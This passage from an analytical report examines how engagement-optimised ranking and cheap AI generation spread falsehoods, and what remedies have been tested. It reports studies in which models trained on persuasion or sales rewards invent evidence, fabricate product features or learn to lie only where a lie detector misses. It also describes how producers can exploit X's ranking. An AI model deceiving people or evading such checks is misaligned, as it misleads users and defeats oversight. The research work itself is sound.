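The argument also does not explain all of the older Twitter results. An outlet can time its falsehoods only if the same readers return to it. Many rumours reach people through a chain of strangers, and novelty or fear may better explain why those rumours spread.

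### Cheap posts and paid engagement

In the example, the outlet loses engagement every time it chooses a false story over a true one. An outlet that cared only about clicks would publish the truth in both periods, so the strategy makes sense only for someone who wants falsehoods to spread. This can change when true stories cost more to produce. Suppose each percentage point of engagement earns the outlet $10, reporting a true story costs $50 and generating a false one with AI costs almost nothing. In a trusting period, the true story makes $70 in profit and the false one about $100. The outlet then has a financial reason to publish falsehoods, mixed with enough true stories to keep its readers' trust.

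Some platforms pay producers a share of advertising revenue or a bonus that depends on audience response. These producers' income therefore depends on how the platform ranks their posts, and cheap AI generation lets them try many more posts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of a page's posts present a made-up story as fact. Those posts become hits 2% of the time, the others 0.5%, and each hit earns $500. The average post brings in $3.25. If each post takes a person $20 worth of time, the page loses money. If a model makes each post for five cents, a thousand posts cost $50 and earn about $3,250.

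About 31% of the hits are invented stories, compared with 10% of all the posts. If the owner asks the model for more posts like the hits, and the new batch has the same mix, the share of invented stories rises from 10% to 31%. A second round raises it to 64%. The owner gets the test results free from the feed and never has to ask for false stories.

Parts of X's system make this sort of testing easier. To give newcomers a chance, the August code could lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in some users' feeds. According to Mick, by December accounts with up to 50,000 followers could get this boost for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and early likes helped decide which posts got it. The feature helps honest newcomers, but it also lets producers test drafts quickly.

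X limits the gain from posting in volume by reducing the score of each further post from the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the fourth about 34%. A producer could get around this by spreading posts over several accounts. Mick reports that X has written a rule that would show only one copy when several accounts post the same image, but has not switched it on. A producer could weaken such a rule by using an image generator to make a slightly different picture for each account.

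Producers can also use the published weights to decide what to aim for. Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to reach more people on X was to get users to copy and share links. It added that divisive comments still worked but were risky, because reports and blocks bring penalties. The advice in Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* included posting while followers are awake and concentrating on replies between mutual followers. None of this advice recommends falsehood, but producers can use the same knowledge to promote any post, true or false.

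X has responded with labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In its description of the label for replies, X says "Predicted replies are not counted" when it ranks such a post. If the false hospital post received that label, its score at the December weights would fall from 0.128 to 0.028. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, because the final switch is not in the public code.

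The label targets bait, so it would miss a false claim that provokes people without asking them to do anything. X also has an "llm slop" label, which, according to Mick, covers AI-written replies under large accounts. This second label suggests that X considers machine-written replies a problem, but it doesn't show how common or how false they are.

### Where intent enters

The publisher in Stewart and colleagues' model intends to deceive readers with false stories and uses true ones to gain their trust. The page owner who tests cheap posts may want only money. Like the shopkeeper with the watch cases, she is careless if she never checks what the AI model writes. But if she knows the model invented a story and presents it as real, she intends to deceive.

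The engineers who choose the weights usually do not aim to create false beliefs either. They may give replies a high weight because they hope to encourage conversation. But Bier said that X was "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Staff who know this and keep the weight foresee the anger it produces, even if they regret it. To foresee false beliefs, they would also need evidence about the accuracy of the posts that the ranking promotes.

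Readers can spread a falsehood while trying to stop it. If a nurse replies to the hospital post to say that the hospital is staying open, her reply may lead X's model to predict more replies from her to similar posts, which raises their scores in her feed.

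## How much of this reaches people, and what it does to them

Claims about the scale of AI-made deception often blur the differences between how much misleading content AI systems produce and how much of it people see, believe and act on. People believe only some of what they see and act on only some of what they believe. A count of replies to the false hospital post, for example, would include the nurse who corrected it along with everyone who believed it. None of these amounts shows how much of the problem comes from optimising for clicks, sales or approval, because a person can also ask a model for a lie, and a model can make a mistake that no reward encouraged.

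The evidence is best for what people see and worst for the contribution of optimisation.

### How much AI systems produce

Researchers can test chatbots fairly easily by asking them questions and checking the answers. *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes a talk by Katherine Maher, the head of the US broadcaster NPR, about one such test by public service media organisations. They asked commercial AI systems about the news, and 45% of the answers had significant problems, mostly missing or misleading attributions. About 20% of the answers contained outdated information or a seriously wrong invented detail, and this figure is closer to a rate of misinformation. News questions are harder than most because the correct answer can change within a day.

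Websites and social media posts are harder to count. People can't reliably recognise AI-written text by reading it, so a survey of the web needs an automatic detector, and the detector's mistakes have to be removed from the result. If the detector flags a share a of all pages, catches a share s of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is

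p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 13.5% of all pages, catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is then 10%. If the detector actually flags 8% of human-written pages, the true share is only 6.7%. An error of three percentage points in the false-alarm rate can therefore change the estimate by a third. Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a page, and many AI-written pages are accurate.

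### What people see on six platforms

The most thorough measurement of exposure is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The fact-checking organisation and its partners in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain searched six platforms in October 2025 for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used about 100 keywords in each language, half of them neutral, such as "migrants", and half ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam".

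The searches found about 3.3 million posts. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant ones, then sampled 500 posts for each platform in each country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. The sample therefore reflects the posts people see rather than all the posts that exist.

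Professional fact-checkers then sorted the posts. The share of misleading posts is

misleading / (misleading + credible + unverifiable)

where most "unverifiable" posts are opinions. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the sample and agreed with the first 85% of the time.

The table gives this share with its 95% confidence interval, and the share of misleading posts that contained AI-made images or video. The last two columns show the average number of likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers, for reliable accounts and for accounts that repeatedly posted misleading content.

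| Platform | Misleading posts | AI-made share of misleading posts | Interactions, high-credibility accounts | Interactions, low-credibility accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% | 12.7 | 27 |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% | 0.70 | 8.0 |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% | 1.26 | 11.9 |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% | 4.3 | 13.3 |
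| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The study's figures, including the one-quarter for TikTok, are higher than the share of misleading content in an ordinary user's feed. The researchers chose topics that attract misinformation and left out entertainment and sport, which suits a study of public debate but raises the figures. They also dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. The confidence intervals account for sample size and disagreements between fact-checkers, but not the choice of keywords. Results also varied by country. On TikTok, the misleading share was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

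In another respect the figures are too low, because they leave out "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood, much like the virtual shop assistant's paltering. Counting these posts raises the share to 40.5% on TikTok, 29% on Facebook and 26% on YouTube.

### AI-made posts, their views and their labels

Multiplying two columns of the table gives a rough estimate of exposure to AI-made misleading posts. On TikTok, 24% of 25% is 6%. The researchers sampled posts in proportion to their views, so about 6 in every 100 views of posts included in the formula above went to an AI-made misleading post. The figure is about 2.3% on YouTube, 1% on Facebook and less than 0.5% on X and Instagram.

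The fact-checkers identified AI-made pictures and videos by eye. They did not look for AI-written text and will have missed the most convincing fakes, so the true shares are probably higher.

Science Feedback reports that the AI-made misleading posts in its sample had about 34 million views, or 1.8% of the sample's 1.9 billion. This figure covers only the sampled posts, so it isn't an estimate of the total audience in Europe. Simple multiplication wouldn't give that total either, because posts with many views were more likely to be sampled.

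Only 16.5% of the AI-made misleading posts were visibly labelled as synthetic. Science Feedback also gives labelling rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. These figures add up to 16.7%, so they are probably the labelled posts on each platform as a percentage of all the AI-made misleading posts. They can't all be rates within each platform, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%.

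One unlabelled YouTube video in the sample featured "Dr Isabela Navarro", an AI-made doctor with a white coat and fake diplomas, who claimed that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views, and its channel, which posted only videos of this doctor, earned money from YouTube. Whoever made the video wanted viewers to believe the doctor was real, but may not have cared whether the claim about honey was true. Science Feedback counts deliberate and accidental falsehoods together because it is rarely possible to tell which is which from a single post, so its figures don't measure how much of this content is deception without intent.

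### How large the engagement gap is

Science Feedback calls the ratio between the last two columns of the table the "misinformation premium". It is about 11 on YouTube, 10 on X and 2 on TikTok, while LinkedIn shows no significant difference. The published ratios for Facebook and Instagram, 9 and 4, are higher than the 7.7 and 3.1 implied by the averages in the table.

Science Feedback's full report divides YouTube accounts into four groups by number of followers. Within these groups, low-credibility accounts get about 5.1, 6.6, 2.4 and 2.9 times as many interactions per post as high-credibility ones. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives a figure of about eleven for accounts "of comparable size", but that is the ratio for all accounts together. It is larger because small accounts tend to get more interactions per follower,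 and low-credibility accounts are usually smaller, averaging 440,000 followers compared with about 1.5 million for high-credibility accounts.

When accounts were grouped by number of followers, low-credibility accounts led in all four groups on Facebook, X and Instagram. On TikTok, there was a difference only in the group with the most followers. The gap therefore exists on most of the platforms, but its size depends heavily on which accounts the researchers compare.

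The way they found the accounts may also exaggerate it. One of their two lists contained the accounts whose posts had the most views in the October data. A small account could get onto this list only if its posts did unusually well, so its interactions per follower would also look unusually high. Fact-checkers compiled the other list before any data collection, and it gave broadly similar results.

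Accounts that drew more interactions did not always gain followers faster. On X, low-credibility accounts gained followers at 1.4% a month, compared with 0.4% for high-credibility accounts. On TikTok, high-credibility accounts grew faster, at 4.3% a month compared with 1.6%.

### From seeing to believing and acting

Views and interactions do not measure belief, because a view may last only a second and a comment may be an objection. The best evidence on belief still comes from experiments. In these, people who talked with an AI could hardly tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, and an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory made people more confident in the theory. But the researchers paid those people to take part, while someone scrolling through a feed may not finish reading the claim.

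Asking a platform's users what they believe would not show whether a false post changed their minds. A feed tends to show the post to people who are likely to react to it, and some of them may have believed the claim already. Those who saw the post could therefore believe the claim more often than those who didn't, even if the post had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need the platform to withhold the post from some users at random and then compare what the two groups believe.

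Evidence about behaviour outside experiments is mostly indirect. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined 112 pieces of content made or altered by AI from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, fake audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times in total. Full Fact judged that 94 of them (83.9%) gave a substantially false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

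Full Fact then assessed each item using a model of harm from an earlier research project. It judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none. These are expert judgements about what could happen, not measurements of actual harm.

The 112 items are also selected examples rather than a random sample. They show which kinds of harm are plausible, but they can't support the report's opening statement that more people in the UK are exposed to AI-made falsehoods than ever before. That may well be true, but testing it would take repeated samples of what people see, like those Science Feedback has begun to collect.

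Experiments offer firmer evidence that AI can change what people do. In the donation test by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave real money to Save the Children after talking with an AI. In the bookshop experiment, readers chose the books that a chatbot promoted. But researchers arranged the conversations in both experiments.

### Why laboratory persuasion may not carry over

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems can persuade but expects this to matter less than many people fear. He argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

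The argument has a simple arithmetic behind it:

people persuaded = people approached × share who engage × share of those who change their minds

Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 voters to discuss a policy with its chatbot. If 1% accept and a tenth of those change their minds, the campaign has persuaded 100 people. A chatbot twice as persuasive would persuade 200, but 99,000 of the invited voters would still not have read its argument. In the experiments, almost everyone engaged because the researchers had recruited and paid them.

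Cost estimates also suggest that AI would hardly transform elections. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaign managers. But persuasion doesn't become hundreds of times cheaper, even though a chatbot's words cost almost nothing, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which the estimate includes.

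Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluding that AI's success at persuasion in studies does not translate into influence in the world. He argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use models that out-argue champion debaters, so if this ability worked outside the laboratory, people should be able to see it working. He finds no evidence that it does.

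Researchers who study AI persuasion share some of this doubt. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the largest experiments, points out that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a survey. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI systems probably do not match professional persuaders outside the lab, though he stresses how hard this is to know.

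Most of the AI's influence in the debating experiment also disappeared within five to ten months, and a real voter would hear opposing arguments in the meantime. In a contested election, both sides can use the same models, so some of their effects may cancel out.

### What the sceptics could be missing

Tadepalli infers from a lack of evidence that there is no effect. The strength of that inference depends on how likely people would be to notice an effect. Suppose someone initially puts the probability that AI is shifting many votes at 50%. Hearing of no effect should lower that to 9% if a real one would be noticed nine times in ten, but only to 41% if it would be noticed three times in ten.

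Effects on voters are probably hard to detect. Suppose that 2% of voters have a long political conversation with a biased chatbot before an election, and that it shifts their support for a candidate by an average of 3 points. National support then moves by 0.06 points, far too little to detect in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. The final count would not reveal the change either, because nobody knows what the result would otherwise have been. However, an effect that small would decide only an extremely close election. Many modest effects could go unnoticed, but a chatbot that changed minds on a national scale would be much less likely to.

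Privacy makes deception harder to detect. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that journalists and watchdogs can expose a misleading political advertisement because other people see it, whereas only one person sees a chatbot's answer. It gives the example of an exhausted nurse with money worries who asks her employer's chatbot whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. If the chatbot favours the hospital's interests, she has no easy way to find out.

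The attention argument is also weaker outside politics. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas chatbot users, like the nurse, come with questions. So do people using search engines, and Zuckerman reports that more than two-thirds of Google searches now end without a click on any link, so many people may read an AI-written summary and look no further. Feeds rank posts to capture attention. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as forms of persuasion, and experiments with paid volunteers hardly test either.

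AI-written persuasion is already used in commerce. AdLlama won more clicks for real Facebook advertisements, but we know this only because Meta ran a test and published it. A shop that tunes its sales chatbot has no obvious reason to do either, and a customer who buys the wrong television may blame herself rather than the chatbot. The scam advertisements on Meta's platforms also became measurable largely because a journalist obtained internal documents.

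The sceptics therefore have the better case on mass political persuasion, where people must first choose to listen and large effects would be hard to hide. Their evidence applies much less to small falsehoods in shopping, advice and search, where people are already paying attention and few outsiders are checking.

### How much comes from optimising for a metric

To say how much deception is due to optimisation, researchers would need to know what people would have seen and believed without it. If B is the number of false beliefs that a system causes and B₀ is the number that the same system would cause without the optimisation, the share due to optimisation is

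(B − B₀) / B

Almost nobody has measured B₀ for a deployed system. The share of AI-made content is not a substitute for that measurement, because a fraudster can generate a fake video with a single prompt and never look at the response, and a feed tuned to engagement can promote a falsehood that a person wrote.

Science Feedback interprets the misinformation premium as a sign that platforms' algorithms amplify misleading content. Its view counts for YouTube, X and TikTok allow a partial check, because interactions per follower equal views per follower multiplied by interactions per view. On X, low-credibility accounts got about five times as many views and ten times as many interactions per follower, so each view produced roughly twice as many interactions. The pattern on YouTube was similar. On TikTok, the whole difference came from views per follower.

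Ranking could explain much of the difference in views, but so could people sharing posts with friends or searching for them. The older Twitter study found that false stories travelled further even when the feed was mostly chronological. X's ranking also responds to predicted reactions, so some of the additional views may exist only because of the stronger reactions, which makes it hard to separate the two.

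According to Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*, LinkedIn's low share of misinformation and lack of a premium show that platforms' product choices matter. They may, but LinkedIn also differs from TikTok in how people use it. People post on LinkedIn under their own names, in front of colleagues and possible employers, which gives them a reason to be careful however the platform ranks posts.

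An experiment inside one platform would avoid this problem. The platform could randomly assign some users to its usual feed and others to a feed that ignores predicted engagement, then give fact-checkers a sample of the posts each group saw without revealing which feed they came from. The fact-checkers would need to judge about 3,800 posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misleading posts from 12% to 10%, or more if many users saw the same posts. Science Feedback judged about 2,000 per platform, so the work is feasible. A later survey could test whether the groups' beliefs differed.

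Such a test would still miss how producers respond to a new ranking. If only a tenth of users get the new feed, a page owner whose income depends on clicks will keep writing for the rest, and both groups will see posts designed for the old engagement ranking. To measure how producers respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language for several months and compare it with others that kept the old one.

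Training a model on clicks and ranking posts by engagement can also reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's posts are false without this training and 4% are false with it, and that ranking by engagement gives each false post 50% more views than a true one. False posts then get 5.9% of views. Removing only the training lowers this by 2.9 points, to 3.0%, and removing only the ranking lowers it by 1.9 points, to 4.0%. These reductions add up to 4.8 points, but removing both lowers the share by only 3.9 points, to 2%. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the increase between training and ranking, and an experiment would have to test all four combinations to measure how much the effect of one depends on the other.

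Outside researchers can't run these experiments without help from the platforms, which have often refused even simpler requests. Science Feedback asked all six for a random sample of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube allowed automated searches of their data, while X rejected the application for access. In January 2026, Science Feedback also asked the platforms how much they paid particular accounts and whether particular posts had earned money. None had answered by the time it published its report. To study optimisation, researchers would need more data, including the score each post received, the versions a producer or advertiser tested, and a record of which texts came from the platform's own AI tools.

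Meta has already run a suitable experiment for advertising. It randomly assigned advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had not been trained on clicks. If Meta still has the texts, fact-checkers could randomly sample each group and compare the claims with what the businesses actually sold. The difference in the rate of false claims would directly estimate the effect of training on clicks.

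## Changing the metric, filtering falsehoods and warning the audience

Optimisation spreads a falsehood in stages: a reward favours it, a system publishes it, a feed promotes it and a reader believes it. Researchers have tested remedies at each stage, mostly in simulations or paid online experiments.

### Penalising falsehood in the reward

Telling a model to be accurate is easy, and it made a chatbot much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But it did not stop El and Zou's models from inventing details, because their training reward did not depend on whether they followed the instruction. A stronger remedy is to subtract a penalty for falsehoods from the reward.

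Wei and colleagues tried this with their prosecutor models. An auditing model checked each trial for 11 misaligned strategies, some distortive, such as inventing evidence, and some coercive, such as pressing the juror to change belief. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward became

rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

A juror who starts at 10% can move by at most 0.9, so each strategy costs a third of the largest possible gain.

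After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut the use of misaligned strategies by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Training with the penalty made the models only 26–27% more persuasive, whereas training without it, and with a simpler prompt, had made the smaller model about 75% more persuasive and the larger one more than twice as persuasive. An operator who used the penalty would therefore win fewer sales or votes.

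Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove. This may be partly because the auditor records only whether a strategy appears in a trial, not how often, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. That would change if the formula penalised each false claim.

The trade-off improved when Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 614 clean sets of arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72% and 61%, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%. But the same auditing model set the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the fall may come from prosecutors learning to word their arguments in ways the auditor missed.

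After being taught to recognise fabrications, the models could identify them almost perfectly, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The reward still favoured invented evidence, so training continued to reinforce it.

A penalty on false sentences also misses paltering, which misleads people with true statements. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalise the effect on the listener instead. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

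(distance of the listener's beliefs from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the speaker's turns

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's hints raise this to 90%, the distance between the buyer's belief and the truth grows by 0.4, even if the seller never mentions a garage. Belief misalignment, which measures this distance, had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

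Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to lower this measure while playing a seller who invites a buyer to view a house. Its normalised score was 0.11, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but its task success was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. A model they trained only to succeed, using a different algorithm, had the same task success of 0.40, so the honesty reward may not have caused the loss. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of success.

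Both experiments used simulated listeners and gave the judge a list of the true facts. A shop has such a list for its own products, but no such list exists for most of what people ask a general chatbot.

The penalty must also allow for "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1. If "I don't know" scores 0, the model scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If "I don't know" scores −0.5, that threshold falls to 25%, so the model guesses more. If it scores 0.5, the threshold rises to 75%, and the model withholds many answers that would have been right. *TruthRL* (2025) reports both effects in training and finds that a neutral score works best.

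### Asking for ratings after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses hindsight feedback, in which users rate the assistant only after they know the outcome. This avoids rewarding claims that users can't yet check. In a virtual shop, a simulated customer talked to an assistant, decided whether to buy, then gave feedback after learning whether the purchase met her requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. A language model simulated the outcome, so nobody had to wait for a real purchase.

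A false claim can raise an immediate rating by raising what the customer expects from the product, but a hindsight rating depends much more on the product itself. Even an imperfect simulation can help, because the assistant's claims don't affect the simulation's errors.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
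|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the choice to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value is −1 for a product that lacks what the customer needed and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. But an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good.

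The study used only ten shopping scenarios and replies generated in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real shop. People who bought nothing also got no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a suitable purchase would not be blamed, much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot avoided blame by discouraging travel. Many political claims also have no outcome that a voter will ever see.

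The equivalent for an advertiser would be to judge ads by the purchases that customers keep, rather than by clicks. This takes longer and needs far more data. If 3% of views lead to a click and 0.1% to a purchase that the customer keeps, detecting the same relative improvement takes about 31 times as many views. Meta could perhaps get that many, but a small shop might wait years for a clear result. The advertiser would also lose sales to customers who would have regretted buying.

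Liang and colleagues believed that existing shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, learned from users' immediate satisfaction. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction does not necessarily mean asking users for feedback once they know whether the advice was right.

### Penalties based on complaints

An online marketplace usually can't check its sellers' claims against the products. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose using buyers' complaints instead. They simulated a market in which language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Even with instructions to be honest, models under pressure to compete fabricated 63–80% of the product features they added.

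In each round, the proposed rule lowers a seller's reputation by

c (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, τ is the rate that the marketplace tolerates, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The marketplace tolerates some complaints because satisfied buyers also complain by mistake. With τ at 7.5%, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers examine less closely. At the chosen value of 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as one with no reputation.

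Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty that tolerated no complaints. The rule protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but by itself it hardly changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell substantially only when, after a seller's score dropped, the researchers also added a note to its prompt suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When the models kept the note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

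Dishonest sellers bear most of the cost, but the rule works only after some buyers have been deceived and have noticed. A buyer will find out that a "waterproof" case leaks, but may never learn that an "organic" shirt is not organic. The rule has been tested only in simulation.

### Checking messages before they go out

A filter removes false messages before anyone sees them, without changing the reward. One way to do this is to compare a text with a source document, such as a product description. A checking model splits the text into claims, checks each one against the source and rejects the text if any claim lacks support. Such a check would have stopped the silicone pitch.

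This test rejects true details if the source leaves them out. It also accepts false details if the source contains them, as does the *Interactor* system's check on advertisements.

Even an imperfect filter can reverse the growth of falsehoods. In the earlier example, which starts with 2% false messages, each round of selection multiplies the ratio of false to true messages by 1.2. If a filter first removes a share d of the false messages, the multiplier becomes

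1.2 (1 − d)

The share of false messages falls if the filter removes more than 1/6 of them, or about 17%, each round (d > 1/6). With d at 30%, the share falls from 2% to less than 0.4% in ten rounds. If the filter also wrongly removes 5% of true messages, d must exceed about 21%, and honest writers lose some of their work.

The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every falsehood. Suppose instead that it always misses a tenth of them, perhaps because they contain no checkable detail, and catches half of the rest. It then removes 45% of all falsehoods in the first round, far more than the 17% that seems to be required. But the kind it always misses still grows by a factor of 1.2 per round.

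| Round | False messages | Falsehoods that the filter would catch next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7.3% | almost none |

For the first five rounds the filter seems to work. By the thirteenth, false messages are more common than at the start, and the filter finds almost nothing to remove. An operator who judged the problem by the number of removals would think it had been solved. To notice the change, the operator would need people to check a random sample of the messages that passed.

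Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a similar problem in training. They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used it when labelling about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average lie is worth

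−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

which is less than the truth's 1 point once t exceeds a third. Even at its most cautious setting, their detector caught about 35% of lies, so lying at random should not have paid. Yet reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out new answers, sometimes produced models that lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. The best strategy under these rewards is to tell only the lies that the detector misses.

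Training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest original. Learning from fixed pairs of answers, which lets a model explore less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A company that filters its training data should therefore limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, as Meta's researchers did with AdLlama for other reasons.

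Filters are the most familiar of these remedies. Their drawbacks depend on how strict they are. With Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected fraudsters, for example, users lose money to the scams it misses.

### Ranking by preference and agreement

A platform can also change what its feed rewards. It could survey some users about which posts they want to see, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score. In the hospital example, the false post scored 0.12 at X's August weights and the accurate one 0.11. If users have a 60% chance of saying they want to see the accurate post and a 30% chance for the false one, the accurate post ranks first when the weight on this prediction is more than about 0.033. A small weight is enough here because the two scores are close, but a larger one would be needed if the false post had much higher engagement.

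Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and partisanship. But they re-sorted posts that people had already rated, so their analysis can't show whether people would have used Twitter less under this ranking.

In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' test of value sliders, ranking by values was almost unrelated to ranking by engagement. This suggests that a platform that used only values would lose much of the engagement that its ranking now adds, and probably some advertising revenue. Users would also have to set the sliders.

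Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose a partisan post has the approval of 60% of one political side and 5% of the other, while a plain news report has 30% and 25%. The partisan post has the higher average, 32.5% to 27.5%. If the platform scores each post by the lower of its two figures, the report ranks higher, 25% to 5%.

X uses this principle in Community Notes, a feature in which users write corrections to posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. The feature relies on volunteers, and a false post can spread while they write and rate notes. Using cross-party approval to order a whole feed would be a much larger change. It would also do little against non-political falsehoods, because a video claiming that honey raises testosterone might appeal to both sides equally.

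### Warning readers

The last remedies prepare the reader for the message rather than removing it. In 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, reviewed experiments on AI-generated misinformation. The review combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*.

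Giving people information before they saw a falsehood worked most consistently. The information could be a short explanation of how AI systems produce text, a reminder that they make errors, or a prompt to think about accuracy. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that it made misinformation seem 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations less credible. If credibility ratings follow a bell curve, a typical reader with the information would find a falsehood less credible than 57–67% of readers without it do. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments in the United States and Western Europe, and people may pay less attention to a warning while scrolling through a feed.

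A warning can also address a specific rumour. Before the 2024 US election, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written warnings about five false claims, including one about hacked elections, with 4,293 registered voters. Some voters read a warning and others read an unrelated article about remote work. All then read a persuasive article promoting the false claim.

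The final version of the study appeared in October 2026. WashU, one author's university, reports that belief in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people without a warning and fell slightly among those with one. The researchers estimated that, compared with no warning, the warning lowered belief by 0.55 points immediately and 0.17 points a week later. Confidence in the national vote count was 0.19 points higher with the warning, but this difference did not last the week.

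WashU also reports a reduction of about 1 point among Republicans and moderates after a week. That is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.17, unless the larger figure measures something else, such as the change since the start of the study. The earlier version found no significant differences between parties.

An election office could produce these warnings cheaply. Experts refined the AI's instructions once, using official election-security information, and the warnings it then wrote worked as well without further human review as with it. Getting voters to read a warning before they met the rumour, and again as its effect faded, would be harder. This approach also requires someone to know the rumour in advance, which is impossible for a detail that a sales chatbot invents for one customer.

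Labels on the message avoid that problem, and several platforms already use them. But their effects vary widely with wording, design and source, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka warn that a poor label can backfire. In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning made little difference to how often a persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books. Having an AI assistant read the message for the user may not help either. Yang and colleagues had four language models choose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, and each model chose the listing with the invented feature at least 80% of the time.

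General warnings can also make people distrust accurate information. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers classified more news as false but were no better at telling true news from false.

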